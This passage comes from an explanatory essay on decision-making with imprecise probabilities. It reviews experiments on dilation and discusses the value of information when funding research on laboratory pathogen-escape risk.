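| Lower price | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Higher price | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Median change | $0 | $0 | +$1.00 |
| Mean change | −$0.56 | +$0.60 | +$2.20 |
| **Unknown urn:** same price | 49% | 70% | 18% |
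| Lower price | 17% | 16% | 59% |
| Higher price | 34% | 14% | 24% |
| Median change | $0 | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Mean change | +$0.57 | +$0.08 | −$0.68 |

These figures come from the 2019 version. Shishkin and Ortoleva gave the same main findings in the abstract of a 2021 version, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published the article in 2023.

Most averse subjects did not lower their price for the 50/50 urn. The price list moves in steps, so a subject whose valuation has not changed may still mark an adjacent step the second time. With that allowance, 69 per cent of averse subjects gave prices compatible with no change. This group overlaps with the 31 per cent who gave a lower price, so between 7 and 11 of the 35 clearly did what the theory predicts.

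The average fall in price was also much smaller than expected. Averse subjects valued the unknown urn at an average of $3.10 less than the 50/50 urn. If they were equally unsure about the bag, a message should have lowered their price by about as much, but the average fall was $0.56. The more averse subjects also didn't reliably lower their prices by more. The data show such a relation, but it disappears without two people who had valued an even chance of $20 at $18.50.

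About half of the subjects averse to unknown odds valued the message at zero, and 37 per cent gave it a negative value, meaning that they would accept it only with a larger prize. But 43 per cent of neutral subjects also gave it a negative value, although on this theory they should not mind receiving it. The dislike of messages therefore doesn't seem to come from that aversion. Some subjects may have wanted to avoid a more complicated question.

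Ambiguity-seeking subjects behaved more as the theory predicts, since 10 of the 17 raised their price. But most of them gave the message no value, although the theory implies they should have been willing to pay for it.

### An urn of unknown composition

The theory makes no general prediction for the unknown urn, because the effect of a message depends on how the subject thinks the urn and the bag are related. Suppose the probability of red and the reliability r can each be 0.3 or 0.7. If every combination is possible, either message widens the range for red from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84, and an averse subject should lower her price from $6 to about $3.10.

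But suppose she thinks that r is 0.7 when the probability of red is 0.3, and 0.3 when the probability of red is 0.7. If the computer names red, the probability of red becomes 0.5 under both measures. If it names blue, the range again widens to about 0.16–0.84.

In the experiment, averse subjects were more likely to raise their price than to lower it, and most seeking subjects lowered theirs. Chance errors could produce this pattern. A subject whose first price for the unknown urn is too low by chance is more likely to count as averse, and her next price will probably be higher even if the message has no effect on her.

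Errors in pricing the 50/50 urn have the opposite effect. Someone who overprices it at first is more likely to count as averse, and her price will then tend to fall. Such errors would bring the averse subjects' results closer to the theory's predictions, so they can't explain why most of those subjects did not lower their price. But these errors could explain part of the rise among seeking subjects, as Shishkin and Ortoleva acknowledge.

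### How far the sample can be trusted

The order of the questions mattered. Of the 23 averse subjects who began with the 50/50 urn, 39 per cent lowered their price after the message, compared with 17 per cent of the 12 who began with the unknown urn. The first group's answers are probably the better test, because nothing about unknown urns had influenced them yet. They are also closer to the theory. Among seeking subjects, 6 of the 7 who began with the 50/50 urn raised their price, but only 4 of the other 10 did, so the finding about people who like unknown odds depends heavily on those seven students.

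Subjects also priced the bet without a message shortly before they priced it with one, so some may have repeated their earlier price out of habit or to be consistent. However, most seeking subjects did change their price.

### Why most averse subjects kept their price

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may ignore a message when using it would harm them. Before processing the message, a subject would consider whether it could improve her bet. An ambiguity-averse subject would decide that it could not and keep her price, whereas an ambiguity-seeking subject would use it. Standard models of updating do not include this choice about whether to use the message. Someone with a single probability function never gains by ignoring free evidence, but someone who applies the maxmin rule one step at a time can.

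Alternatively, subjects may keep to a plan made before the message. A subject who plans to bet on red whichever colour the computer names has an even chance of winning, whatever r is. No other plan has a better worst case, so an averse subject who sticks to it still values her bet at $10. A seeking subject would plan to bet on the colour the computer names, which wins with probability r and is worth $16 if r is 0.8. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed an updating rule that works this way, and it fits the prices of both groups.

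This explanation requires a subject to keep considering what her bet would have paid if the other message had come. Shishkin and Ortoleva cite experiments by Dominiak and colleagues and by Bleichrodt and colleagues in which people were more inclined to disregard such outcomes than to keep to a plan. These results count somewhat against the explanation.

Gul and Pesendorfer designed a different rule, proxy updating, to ensure that at least one possible message does not lower a bet's value. The two messages in this experiment are mirror images, so if one does not lower the value, neither should the other. Shishkin and Ortoleva consider their results strong support for this approach.

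However, the rule does not strictly apply to their experiment. Gul and Pesendorfer defined it for sets of probabilities whose bounds come from giving groups of outcomes weights that add up to 1. A weight on the group "red or blue", for example, represents probability that could belong to either colour. The lower probability of an event is the total weight of the groups that lie wholly inside it. Mathematicians call this kind of lower probability a totally monotone capacity.

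The experiment has four outcomes, one for each combination of ball and message. Each ball color has a probability of exactly 1/2, and so does each message, so no group with a positive weight can contain outcomes that differ in color or message. Every such group is therefore a single outcome, and weights on single outcomes give one ordinary probability function. This means the construction can't represent a subject who is unsure about r.

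Even an extended version of the rule might not explain the seeking subjects. If it kept the probability of each colour at 1/2, seeking subjects would have no more reason to raise their price than averse subjects have to lower theirs.

A simpler possibility is that many subjects expected the computer to tell the truth at least half the time. Suppose r ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. An averse subject can then bet on the colour the computer names, which has a worst-case probability of 0.5, so her price stays at $10. A seeking subject uses the best-case probability, 0.8, and raises her price to $16. The range for red still widens, to 0.5–0.8 after one message and 0.2–0.5 after the other, but the dilation is no longer strict and does not harm the averse subject.

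Shishkin and Ortoleva exclude this case by assuming that subjects who are unsure about r consider values on both sides of 0.5. Nothing about the bag suggests that true messages are more likely, but people may be used to trusting what they read on a screen. The neutral subjects offer some support for this explanation, since 30 per cent raised their price and only 3 per cent lowered it. If a neutral subject thought r was 0.6, a bet on the colour the computer named would be worth $12 to them.

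### Related experiments that do not test dilation directly

Uncertainty about how to interpret a message does not always cause dilation. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) reports an experiment at the University of Toronto that used an urn with nine balls of one colour and one of the other, where red and black were equally likely to be the majority. Subjects said what probability of winning the same prize would be as good as a bet on this urn. They then answered the same question twice more, once supposing that a red ball had been drawn from a second urn and once supposing that a black ball had. The second urn had the same contents as the first plus equal numbers of extra red and black balls. One group knew that there were five extra balls of each colour. The other knew only that there were either none or 45 of each.

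For the first group, a red ball from the second urn raises the probability of red in the first urn from 0.5 to 0.66, and a black ball lowers it to 0.34. For the second group, the probability of red in the first urn is between 0.53 and 0.82 after a red ball and between 0.18 and 0.47 after a black one. Neither range contains 0.5, so there is no dilation. As with the calibrated near-miss indicator, this group knows the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

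Such evidence can still lower a cautious person's values on average. If she uses the lower end of each range, her two values are 0.53 and 0.18, which average about 0.36 instead of 0.5. Epstein and Halevy therefore compared the average of each subject's two later answers with her first answer. Half of the 60 subjects who knew how many balls had gone in gave averages within 2.5 percentage points of their first answer, compared with 32 per cent of the 69 who did not know. Averages were lower than this for 20 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second, and higher for 30 and 36 per cent.

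In 2019 Yucheng Liang compared messages of known reliability with messages of uncertain reliability that were equally informative on average. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that his subjects reacted too weakly to the uncertain messages, especially when the news was good, and that he did not study dilation.

Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, came closer. Their 119 subjects, in Mannheim and Düsseldorf, guessed a number that a computer drew from 0 to 100, and earned more for more accurate guesses. One message meant that the number was below 50. Two others meant that it was above 50, and one of these also meant that it was above a further threshold, such as 86, while the other meant that it was below that threshold. A ball drawn from an urn decided which of the two meant "above", and some subjects did not know the urn's composition.

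Once a subject knows that the number is above 50, the probability that it is below 86 is 36/50, or 0.72. Either of the two unclear messages widens this to the range from 0 to 1. Before any message, the probability that the number lies between 50 and 86 is 0.36. This probability doesn't dilate, because the message for numbers below 50 would reduce it to 0.

A subject who ignores the unclear part of the message guesses 75. This guess is wrong by 18 on average if the number is above 86, and by about 10 if it is between 50 and 86. A subject who uses the maxmin rule guesses 80, which is wrong by 13 on average in both cases. Guesses moved towards the threshold. Some of this shift was anchoring, the tendency to be drawn to any number a question mentions. Among subjects who were good at updating on ordinary messages, Kellner and colleagues found an additional shift in those averse to unknown odds,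 but not in those neutral to them.

These averse subjects evidently did not ignore messages they could not fully interpret. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore only messages that are worthless overall. The messages in their experiment were useful because they always revealed whether the number was above or below 50.

### Other tests of dilation

Kellner and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko, in which people gave up money to avoid the effects of a dilating message. Subjects chose between two similar bets and received the message with either. The message was relevant to the winnings only for the second bet, which paid slightly more in every case. Subjects preferred the first bet, and when they could also choose whether to receive the message, they preferred not to receive it.

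In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, by contrast, most averse subjects did not give the message a negative value. The results may differ because Kops and Pasichnichenko's subjects compared the two bets directly, which could make the harm easier to notice than when people price one bet at a time. The evidence on whether people will pay to avoid dilation is therefore mixed.

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, used repeated draws from an urn of unknown composition instead of messages that might be false. Someone draws a blue or white ball and puts it back, and subjects then price a bet that the next ball will be blue. Suppose they hold a contamination set that gives 10 per cent weight to an arbitrary distribution, and treat the draws as independent under the base distribution. Their probability range for blue then widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59,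 whichever colour is drawn first. With a prize of 1,500 yen, a worst-case price would fall from 675 to about 614 yen.

In the first experiment, 66 students in Japan priced bets on imagined draws. In the second, 41 students saw real draws, and the first two balls were blue. Prices moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. In the second experiment, after the first draw, 15 of the 21 averse subjects raised their price and 17 of the 20 seeking subjects lowered theirs.

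Chance errors could again explain the reversal, because the starting price for the unknown urn was used both to classify subjects and to measure the change. Wada and Kato found a similar reversal between the changes after the first and second draws, which also share a price. They found no relation between a subject's initial attitude and the change after the second draw, which share no price. That is what one would expect if errors caused the reversals.

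Many subjects also had their own theories about the draws. After the first ball, 16 of the 41 thought the other colour was more likely to come next. One subject said after the first ball that seeing its colour had made prediction harder, and nine said so after the second. Wada and Kato consider this an indirect sign of dilation, but it is a weak one because the subjects might have been confused for other reasons.

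### From students' bets to experts' estimates

A person's probability range can widen without changing the price they put on a bet. Someone whose range for red has widened to 0.2–0.8 might still price the bet at $10 by using the midpoint, 0.5. Averse subjects probably did not use the midpoint, or they would have valued the unknown urn as highly as the 50/50 urn. Neutral subjects may have used it, so their prices are weak evidence of whether their ranges dilated.

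The results also don't show how people ought to update. Most of these students kept their price after a message of unknown reliability, but a common response can be a mistake. As with the mystery coin, a person who keeps offering even odds can lose steadily to someone who knows r. Even if every averse subject had lowered her price, that would not have shown that measure-by-measure conditioning is correct.

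Experts on risk may respond differently from students. The students had a few minutes, small stakes and no way to learn anything about the bag. An analyst who receives a count of near misses can ask why staff filed the reports and check how well earlier counts predicted escapes. She also usually has to report an estimate rather than price a bet. Researchers would have to test experts on evidence from their own field to find out how they respond when its reliability is unknown.

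The experiments do give a practical reason to ask experts for more than a best estimate. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1 both before and after seeing a high near-miss count. She may think the count is irrelevant, or she may have set it aside because she doesn't know how to interpret it. Or her range may have widened to 0.048–0.346, as in the earlier example, while her best estimate stayed the same. An interviewer could tell these cases apart by asking what she would conclude if the count were reliable and if it were misleading.

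## Deciding whether to fund research on one stage

An analyst usually wants a near-miss count to inform a decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would cost 1 and officials can remove the risk by spending 0.15 on prevention. As in the earlier example, P(A) is exactly 0.2 and P(B given A) is exactly 0.5, so P(C) is 0.1. The expected loss is 0.10 without prevention and 0.15 with it, so an analyst who has seen no count would not recommend prevention. Should she pay for a reading of the indicator before she decides?

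Whether to fund the research depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if the decision-maker learns the finding first. For someone with a single probability measure, this value is never negative. Good proved this in the 1967 paper that started the discussion of dilation. The idea is older, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

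### Good's theorem

Suppose that someone must choose one of several acts and can first learn which finding in a partition is true. Write U(a given E) for the expected utility of act a after finding E. If she chooses without learning, she gets the best of the acts' averages:

maximum over a of [sum over E of P(E) × U(a given E)].

If she learns first, she can choose the best act after each finding, and she gets the average of the best values:

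sum over E of P(E) × [maximum over a of U(a given E)].

The expected value of choosing an act after learning the finding is at least as large as the expected value of choosing without it. After each finding, the best act does at least as well as the act that is best without learning, and averaging over the findings preserves this inequality. Learning is strictly better unless a single act is best after every finding that has a positive probability.

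With r = 0.9, for example, a positive reading has a probability of 0.26 and raises P(C) to 0.346, while a negative reading lowers P(C) to 0.014. Prevention is therefore worth its cost only after a positive reading. The expected loss with the reading is 0.26 × 0.15 + 0.74 × 0.0135, or 0.049, so the reading is worth 0.10 − 0.049 = 0.051.

The theorem assumes that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the evidence is free, meaning that getting it affects the outcome only by informing her choice. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel. Knowing the ending would change how much the reader enjoys the book, so this evidence isn't free. Research on pathogens isn't free either if publishing it would help someone to cause an escape.

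### Where the proof fails for a set

Suppose the analyst knows only that r lies between 0.3 and 0.9. She follows maxmin expected utility, so she chooses the act whose worst expected loss is smallest, and she decides stepwise, after seeing the reading. A positive reading gives P(C) an upper bound of 0.346, and a negative one gives it an upper bound of 0.184. Both are above 0.15, so she chooses prevention after either reading and loses 0.15 for certain. Without the reading, her expected loss would have been 0.10. If she foresees this, she will accept an additional loss of up to 0.05 to avoid seeing the reading.

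One step of Good's proof still works, because after each reading the act she chooses has a worst case at least as good as that of any other act. The averaging step fails. For a single measure, the expected losses of "don't prevent" after the two readings average to its expected loss now. But its worst-case expected losses are 0.346 after a positive reading and 0.184 after a negative one, and any weighted average of these is higher than its worst case now, which is 0.10. The first comes from the measure with r = 0.9 and the second from the one with r = 0.3, and no measure in the set gives both.

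Dilation harms her here only because it raises the upper bound above the cost of prevention. If prevention cost 0.40, she would not pay for it after either reading, so looking would do no harm.

### Planning in advance

If she fixes now what to do after each reading, she has four plans to choose from. A positive reading has a probability of 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r) = 0.8 − 0.6r, and the catastrophe follows a negative reading with probability 0.1(1 − r). The expected loss from preventing only after a positive reading is therefore

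0.15 × (0.8 − 0.6r) + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.22 − 0.19r.

The same calculation for preventing only after a negative reading gives 0.03 + 0.19r.

| Plan | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prevent | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always prevent | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Prevent only after a positive reading | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.049 |
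| Prevent only after a negative reading | 0.087 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.201 |

With r from 0.3 to 0.9, "never prevent" has the lowest worst-case expected loss, 0.10, which is the same loss she could expect without the reading. The reading is therefore worth 0 to her. Tossing a coin to choose between plans would not help, because every plan has an expected loss of at least 0.10 at r = 0.5.

For each measure taken alone, the value is 0.10 minus the smallest loss in its column, which gives 0.013 at r = 0.3, 0 at r = 0.5 and 0.051 at r = 0.9. The value is 0 for every r between about 0.37 and 0.63, because the indicator is then too weak to justify a change of plan. Across the measures, the value ranges from 0 to 0.051.

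The same reading is worth −0.05 to someone who decides one step at a time, 0 to someone who plans in advance, and from 0 to 0.051 to someone who uses a single probability measure from the set.

For a choice like this one, with two possible readings and a fixed cost of prevention, strict dilation of C always makes the reading worthless to a maxmin planner who doesn't randomize. If she plans to prevent after only one of the readings, some measure gives C a probability above the old upper bound after the other reading, because C dilates. Under that measure, the plan's expected loss is a weighted average of the cost of prevention and this higher probability. The loss is therefore at least the smaller of the cost of prevention and the old upper bound, which is the worst-case loss she could guarantee without the reading.

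Someone who decides stepwise may want to avoid a reading even when it causes no dilation. With r from 0.6 to 0.9, P(C) is 0.136–0.346 after a positive reading and 0.014–0.071 after a negative one. Neither range contains 0.1, so there is no dilation. But preventing only after a positive reading has a worst-case loss of 0.106, compared with 0.10 without the reading. A planner would therefore ignore the reading, but someone who decides stepwise would act on it, and so would accept up to 0.006 of additional loss to avoid it.

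Acting on a positive reading is sure to help only if the whole range for P(C) after that reading is above 0.15. This requires r to be at least 0.632 under every measure, whereas an r above 0.5 is enough to prevent dilation. With r from 0.7 to 0.9, the lower probability after a positive reading is 0.184. Preventing only after a positive reading has a worst-case loss of 0.087, so the reading is worth at least 0.013. Choosing step by step then leads to the same decision as planning in advance.

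The maxmin rule seems too cautious when r runs from 0.6 to 0.9. By ignoring the reading, the analyst avoids a possible shortfall of 0.006 but gives up a possible gain of 0.051. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each plan with the best plan under the same measure and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under this rule, she would act on a positive reading. With r from 0.3 to 0.9, she would ignore the reading even under minimax regret, unless she can randomize, because acting on a positive reading could leave her 0.163 − 0.087 = 0.076 worse off if the indicator points the wrong way.

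### Is it irrational to pay not to know?

Seidenfeld blames the maxmin rule, but there are other decision rules for sets of measures. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, lets a person choose any act that is best under at least one measure in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler write in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* that this rule sometimes permits her to refuse free evidence but never requires it. If she also breaks ties by using the least informative measure in the set, she will never refuse. For the indicator, that is the measure with r = 0.5, so she would look at the reading and then disregard it.

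Bradley and Steele start from three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, holding a set of probabilities is not irrational, and every plausible decision rule for such sets permits such payments. They test the last claim with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and a person is offered a bet that pays 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and costs 1 if it is white. Before she knows which urn was picked, the bet's expected value is exactly 1. Once she knows, its expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and under the maxmin rule she turns it down. She would therefore pay almost 1 beforehand to avoid learning which urn was picked.

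They then describe the set as a committee. Mrs Black thinks that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr White thinks they are all in the second. By Good's theorem, each would want to know which urn the coin picked if he or she were making the later choice. But the committee will make that choice, and it will refuse the bet whichever urn comes up, so both members prefer not to learn.

A body that funds research has the same problem if other people will decide what to do with the results. In the indicator example, a member who thinks r is 0.9 would pay up to 0.051 for a reading she could act on herself, but nothing for one that would make her colleagues insist on prevention whatever it showed.

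Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if another act has a higher expected utility under every measure. If a person foresees several permissible choices and doesn't know which she will make, one option excludes another only if its worst possible outcome beats the other's best under every measure. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, because each measure's own best act remains permissible after every finding. By Good's theorem, it is therefore always possible that looking will turn out at least as well as not looking.

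But after either reading of the uncalibrated indicator, the range for P(C) includes 0.15, so the rule allows the officials to choose prevention or forgo it. If r is 0.9 and they happen to choose prevention only after a negative reading, their expected loss is 0.201. The rule therefore allows them to give up as much as 0.10 to avoid looking, twice what they would give up under the maxmin rule. Bradley and Steele accept this kind of permission as a drawback of allowing sets of probabilities.

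Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that refusing free evidence is always a mistake. In their example, learning the result of a coin toss widens an event's probability from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. A bet that wins 1 if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value of 0 before the toss. Afterwards, its worst expected value is −0.80, so a maxmin chooser, who picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, would rather accept a certain loss of 0.50. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the result shows her how unsure she is about the connection between the toss and the event, and that what she should do about this depends on her values and goals.

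Pedersen and Wheeler add that someone with a single probability function can also refuse evidence when there are infinitely many possible findings, as Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 1996. If the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities need not add up to the probability of their union, an event can have a probability of 1/2 now and 0 after every finding. Someone who maximizes expected utility with such a function would pay not to learn the finding. In 2008, the same three also found that people with sets of probabilities may pay to avoid evidence. Many philosophers respond to the infinite case by forbidding such probability functions, but respond to dilation by blaming the decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler see no good reason to treat the two differently.

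The infinite case hardly matters for a laboratory with two possible readings, but it shows that someone can be willing to refuse evidence even without using a set of probabilities.

### Making the plan and the later choice agree

Grünwald and Halpern's remedy is to plan in advance, which makes taking a reading harmless, but only if officials keep to the plan once they see the result. Suppose they planned to take no preventive action whatever the reading. After a positive reading, P(C) might be as high as 0.346, and they may want to change their minds.

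Under Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule, the officials would condition only some of the measures on a finding, selecting them so that the earlier plan remains the best choice. For "never prevent" to remain best after a positive reading, no measure they keep may give C a probability above 0.15, so they must drop every measure with r above 0.632. After a negative reading, they must drop those with r below 0.368.

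This makes the choices consistent, but which probability measures remain depends on the decision. If prevention cost 0.30 instead of 0.15, the officials could keep every r up to 0.857 after a positive reading. If they keep as many measures as the rule allows, the new upper probability of the catastrophe equals the cost of preventing it. This is harmless for someone who only needs to make that decision, but it would be a strange way to report a risk estimate to people making other decisions.

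In 2003, Epstein and Schneider restricted the set of measures instead of the updating rule, using a property called rectangularity. A rectangular set contains every combination of the probabilities its measures give after a positive reading, the probabilities they give after a negative reading, and the probabilities they give for the reading itself. The worst-case value of a plan before the reading is then the lowest average of its worst-case values after each reading, so a maxmin chooser never reverses a plan.

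The set for the indicator isn't rectangular, since no value of r gives both 0.346 after a positive reading and 0.184 after a negative one. To make it rectangular, the analyst would have to add measures that combine every possible P(C) after a positive reading (0.048–0.346), every possible P(C) after a negative one (0.014–0.184) and every probability of a positive reading from 0.26 to 0.62. Before any reading, P(C) would then run from

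0.26 × 0.048 + 0.74 × 0.0135 = 0.023 to 0.62 × 0.346 + 0.38 × 0.184 = 0.285.

She would now pay for prevention at once, and also after either reading, so she would never reverse her choice. Neither of the updated ranges contains 0.023–0.285, so C no longer dilates. But she knew at the start that P(C) was 0.1, and the larger set leaves this out. It treats the indicator's reliability as if it could change after she had seen the reading. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) makes the same distinction for models in which a fixed but unknown parameter links what happens in different circumstances. Making the set rectangular breaks that link and produces a different model.

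If the analyst knows the starting probability, neither remedy seems better than committing to a plan and reporting the full range with it.

### Ranges rebuilt after each study

When new data arrive, research groups often make a new best estimate and put a new margin of error around it, instead of conditioning each probability measure in the old set. Yanç compares an inherited set, obtained by updating each earlier measure, with one rebuilt from the current estimate.

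In one example, the probability of a good state starts between 0.3 and 0.7, with a best estimate of 0.5. A signal with a reliability of 0.8 then favours the good state, which raises the best estimate to 0.8. Updating the original range on the signal gives an inherited range of 0.632–0.903. The decision maker must choose between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. With the inherited range, the worst expected value of the risky option is 2 × 0.632 − 1, or about 0.26, so she should choose the safe payoff. If she instead rebuilds the range as 0.7–0.9, the worst expected value is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so she takes the risk. This reverses her earlier plan, even though both ranges fit the new best estimate and no dilation has occurred. Under the inherited range, the switch lowers her worst expected value by about 0.04.

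Yanç also shows what a rebuilt range must look like to always match the inherited one. When every measure assigns the signal the same reliability, the signal multiplies all their odds by the same factor, so the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest cannot change. In the example, this ratio is about 5.4 both before and after the signal, but only 3.9 in the rebuilt range. The extra precision came from choosing a narrower margin, not from the signal.

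A group may have good reason to use a narrower margin, perhaps because the new data came from a better method. Under Yanç's conditions, though, a group can't simultaneously keep a margin of error, match the inherited range after every signal and converge on a single answer. A group that intends to narrow its range as studies come in should say in advance how it will do so, because it may abandon a plan made with the old range once it adopts the new one.

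### Comparing the value of a study with its cost

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes two easily confused ways to value a study. The first is its value to a person who follows a stated rule, such as maxmin. The second is the range of ordinary values that Good's calculation gives when applied to each probability measure separately. For the uncalibrated indicator, the first is 0 and the second is 0–0.051.

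The maxmin value can fall outside that range. Suppose there are two states and two acts, each of which gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, and the probability of the first state may be anything from 0 to 1. Under any single probability measure, learning the state is worth at most 1. It is worth that much when the states are equally likely, because the chooser then expects 0 without the information and 1 with it. A maxmin chooser values each act at −1 without the information, because the state in which it loses may have probability 1. With the information she is certain to gain 1, so the information is worth 2 to her. If she could toss a coin to choose between the acts, she would expect 0 without the information, and it would be worth only 1.

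Iskandar proves that, under a plan fixed in advance, the maxmin value is never negative if officials may choose to act the same way whatever the finding, but it can be negative if every permitted plan makes their action depend on the finding. Suppose the public would not accept officials who treated positive and negative readings alike. The officials' best remaining plan would be to prevent only after a positive reading, which has a worst-case loss of 0.163, so the uncalibrated reading would be worth −0.063. Iskandar considers this unusual in setting research priorities, since analysts are free not to act on inconclusive results. But the officials who receive an alarming result may be less free, and they may not feel bound by a plan someone else made.

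An analyst who wants the range of ordinary values must also check the measures between the extremes. The reading is worth 0.013 at r = 0.3 and 0.051 at r = 0.9, but its lowest value, 0, occurs at values of r in between. In other problems the highest value lies in between. One of Iskandar's examples has a value of 0 at both extremes and about 0.36 at a point inside the set.

The funder can then compare the range of values with the study's cost. If a reading costs 0.01, the uncalibrated indicator is worth buying under only some measures. With r between 0.7 and 0.9, the indicator's value is 0.013–0.051, so it is worth buying under all of them. At a cost of 0.06, a single reading is not worth buying in either case.

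Iskandar applies the method to a standard model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Three versions of the evidence on the treatment's effect, two sources for the baseline risk and two for hospital mortality give twelve probability measures. Under the reference measure, perfect information would be worth about £329 per patient. Over the twelve measures and their mixtures, the value ranges from £84 to £514, and the maxmin value is about £189. The preferred treatment also differs between measures. If research were worth funding only when this value exceeded £250 per patient, an analysis using only the reference measure would support funding it, and would not show that other measures compatible with the evidence do not.

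The range of values seems more useful to a funder than the maxmin value of a plan. A study has no guaranteed value if even one measure in the set implies that it will be uninformative, and a broad set will often contain such a measure. A funder who supported only research with a guaranteed value would seldom find out whether a doubtful indicator works.

### Which study to fund first

The value of one study often depends on whether another will follow. Suppose an analyst with a single probability measure thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Her expected r is 0.6, so a positive reading would raise P(C) only to 0.136. That is below the cost of prevention, so a reading alone is worth nothing to her. A study of past cases that revealed r would also be worth nothing alone, because P(C) would still be 0.1. With both, her expected loss is 0.087 if r is 0.3 and 0.049 if r is 0.9, which averages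 0.068. The two studies together are worth 0.032, but a funder who assessed them separately would reject both.

If the officials have to act soon after the reading, the calibration must also come before it so that they know how to respond. Otherwise, officials who decide stepwise will pay 0.15 for prevention whatever the reading shows.

Once the past cases have shown that r lies between 0.7 and 0.9, more readings become worth buying. Suppose officials take ten independent readings and pay for prevention only if at least six are positive. At r = 0.7, the probability of at least six positives is 0.85 if an escape is coming and 0.05 if not. The officials' expected loss is about 0.046, and smaller for higher values of r. Ten readings are therefore worth at least 0.054, compared with 0.013 for one. Without calibration, no number of readings has a guaranteed value, because the indicator might be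 no better than a coin toss.

The analyst can stop calibrating before she knows r precisely. For a single reading, she needs to establish only that r is above 0.632. Until then, she can't be sure that acting on a positive reading will help. Once she has established it, she knows what to do even if her range for P(C) is still wide. This threshold depends on the cost of prevention. If prevention cost 0.12, the threshold would be about 0.56.

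A funder can compare stages by working out what perfect information about each would be worth, since no study of a stage can be worth more than that. If the officials knew whether an escape was coming, they would pay for prevention only in the 20 per cent of cases in which it was. Their expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so this knowledge is worth 0.07. Suppose instead that they could learn whether an escape would spread beyond control, and that this is unrelated to whether one is coming. They would pay for prevention in half of the cases, for an expected loss of 0.075, so this knowledge is worth 0.025. If prevention cost 0.25, knowing whether an escape would spread would be worth nothing, because P(C) could rise only to 0.2, too low to justify prevention. Knowing whether an escape was coming would still be worth 0.05.

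In this example, research on the first stage should get the larger budget, but that depends on what the officials can do. If they could also buy a cheap vaccine that works only against certain strains, a study of the second stage might be worth more. They may also need such a study before they can trust the first-stage indicator as a guide to C, because the number of near misses might be related to how well staff contain an escape.

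### Why width is a poor measure of success

A funder might judge studies by how much they narrow the range for P(C). The table shows how this criterion applies to a single reading. Before the reading, P(C) is exactly 0.1 in every row, so the range has width 0.

| What the analyst knows about r | Width after a positive reading | Width after a negative reading | Value to a maxmin planner | Value measure by measure |
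|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3–0.9 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0 | 0–0.051 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 0.210 | 0.058 | 0 | 0–0.051 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.013–0.051 |

The calibrated indicator in the bottom row is the only one of the four that is sure to improve the decision, even though it widens the range after either reading. Judging the indicators by width would favor the one in the top row, which is no better than a coin toss.

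Narrowing a range can also be worthless. Suppose a group's range for P(C) is 0.02–0.14 and a study narrows it to 0.05–0.08. The officials would not pay 0.15 for prevention before or after the study. A study that moved the range to 0.16–0.40 would double its width and change their decision.

Width is also easy to manipulate. Without any new evidence about the laboratory, a group can narrow its range by redrawing the margin of error, leaving out a dissenting expert, or adopting an updating rule that discards probability measures.

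A better test is to ask applicants, before funding them, to list the possible findings, the range they would report after each, and what the officials would then do. If the officials would do the same thing after every finding, the study has no value for this decision, however narrow the final range. If they would act differently, the funder can calculate the expected loss under each measure, as in the table of plans, and compare the saving with the cost of the study. The written answers also give the officials a plan to follow when the result arrives.
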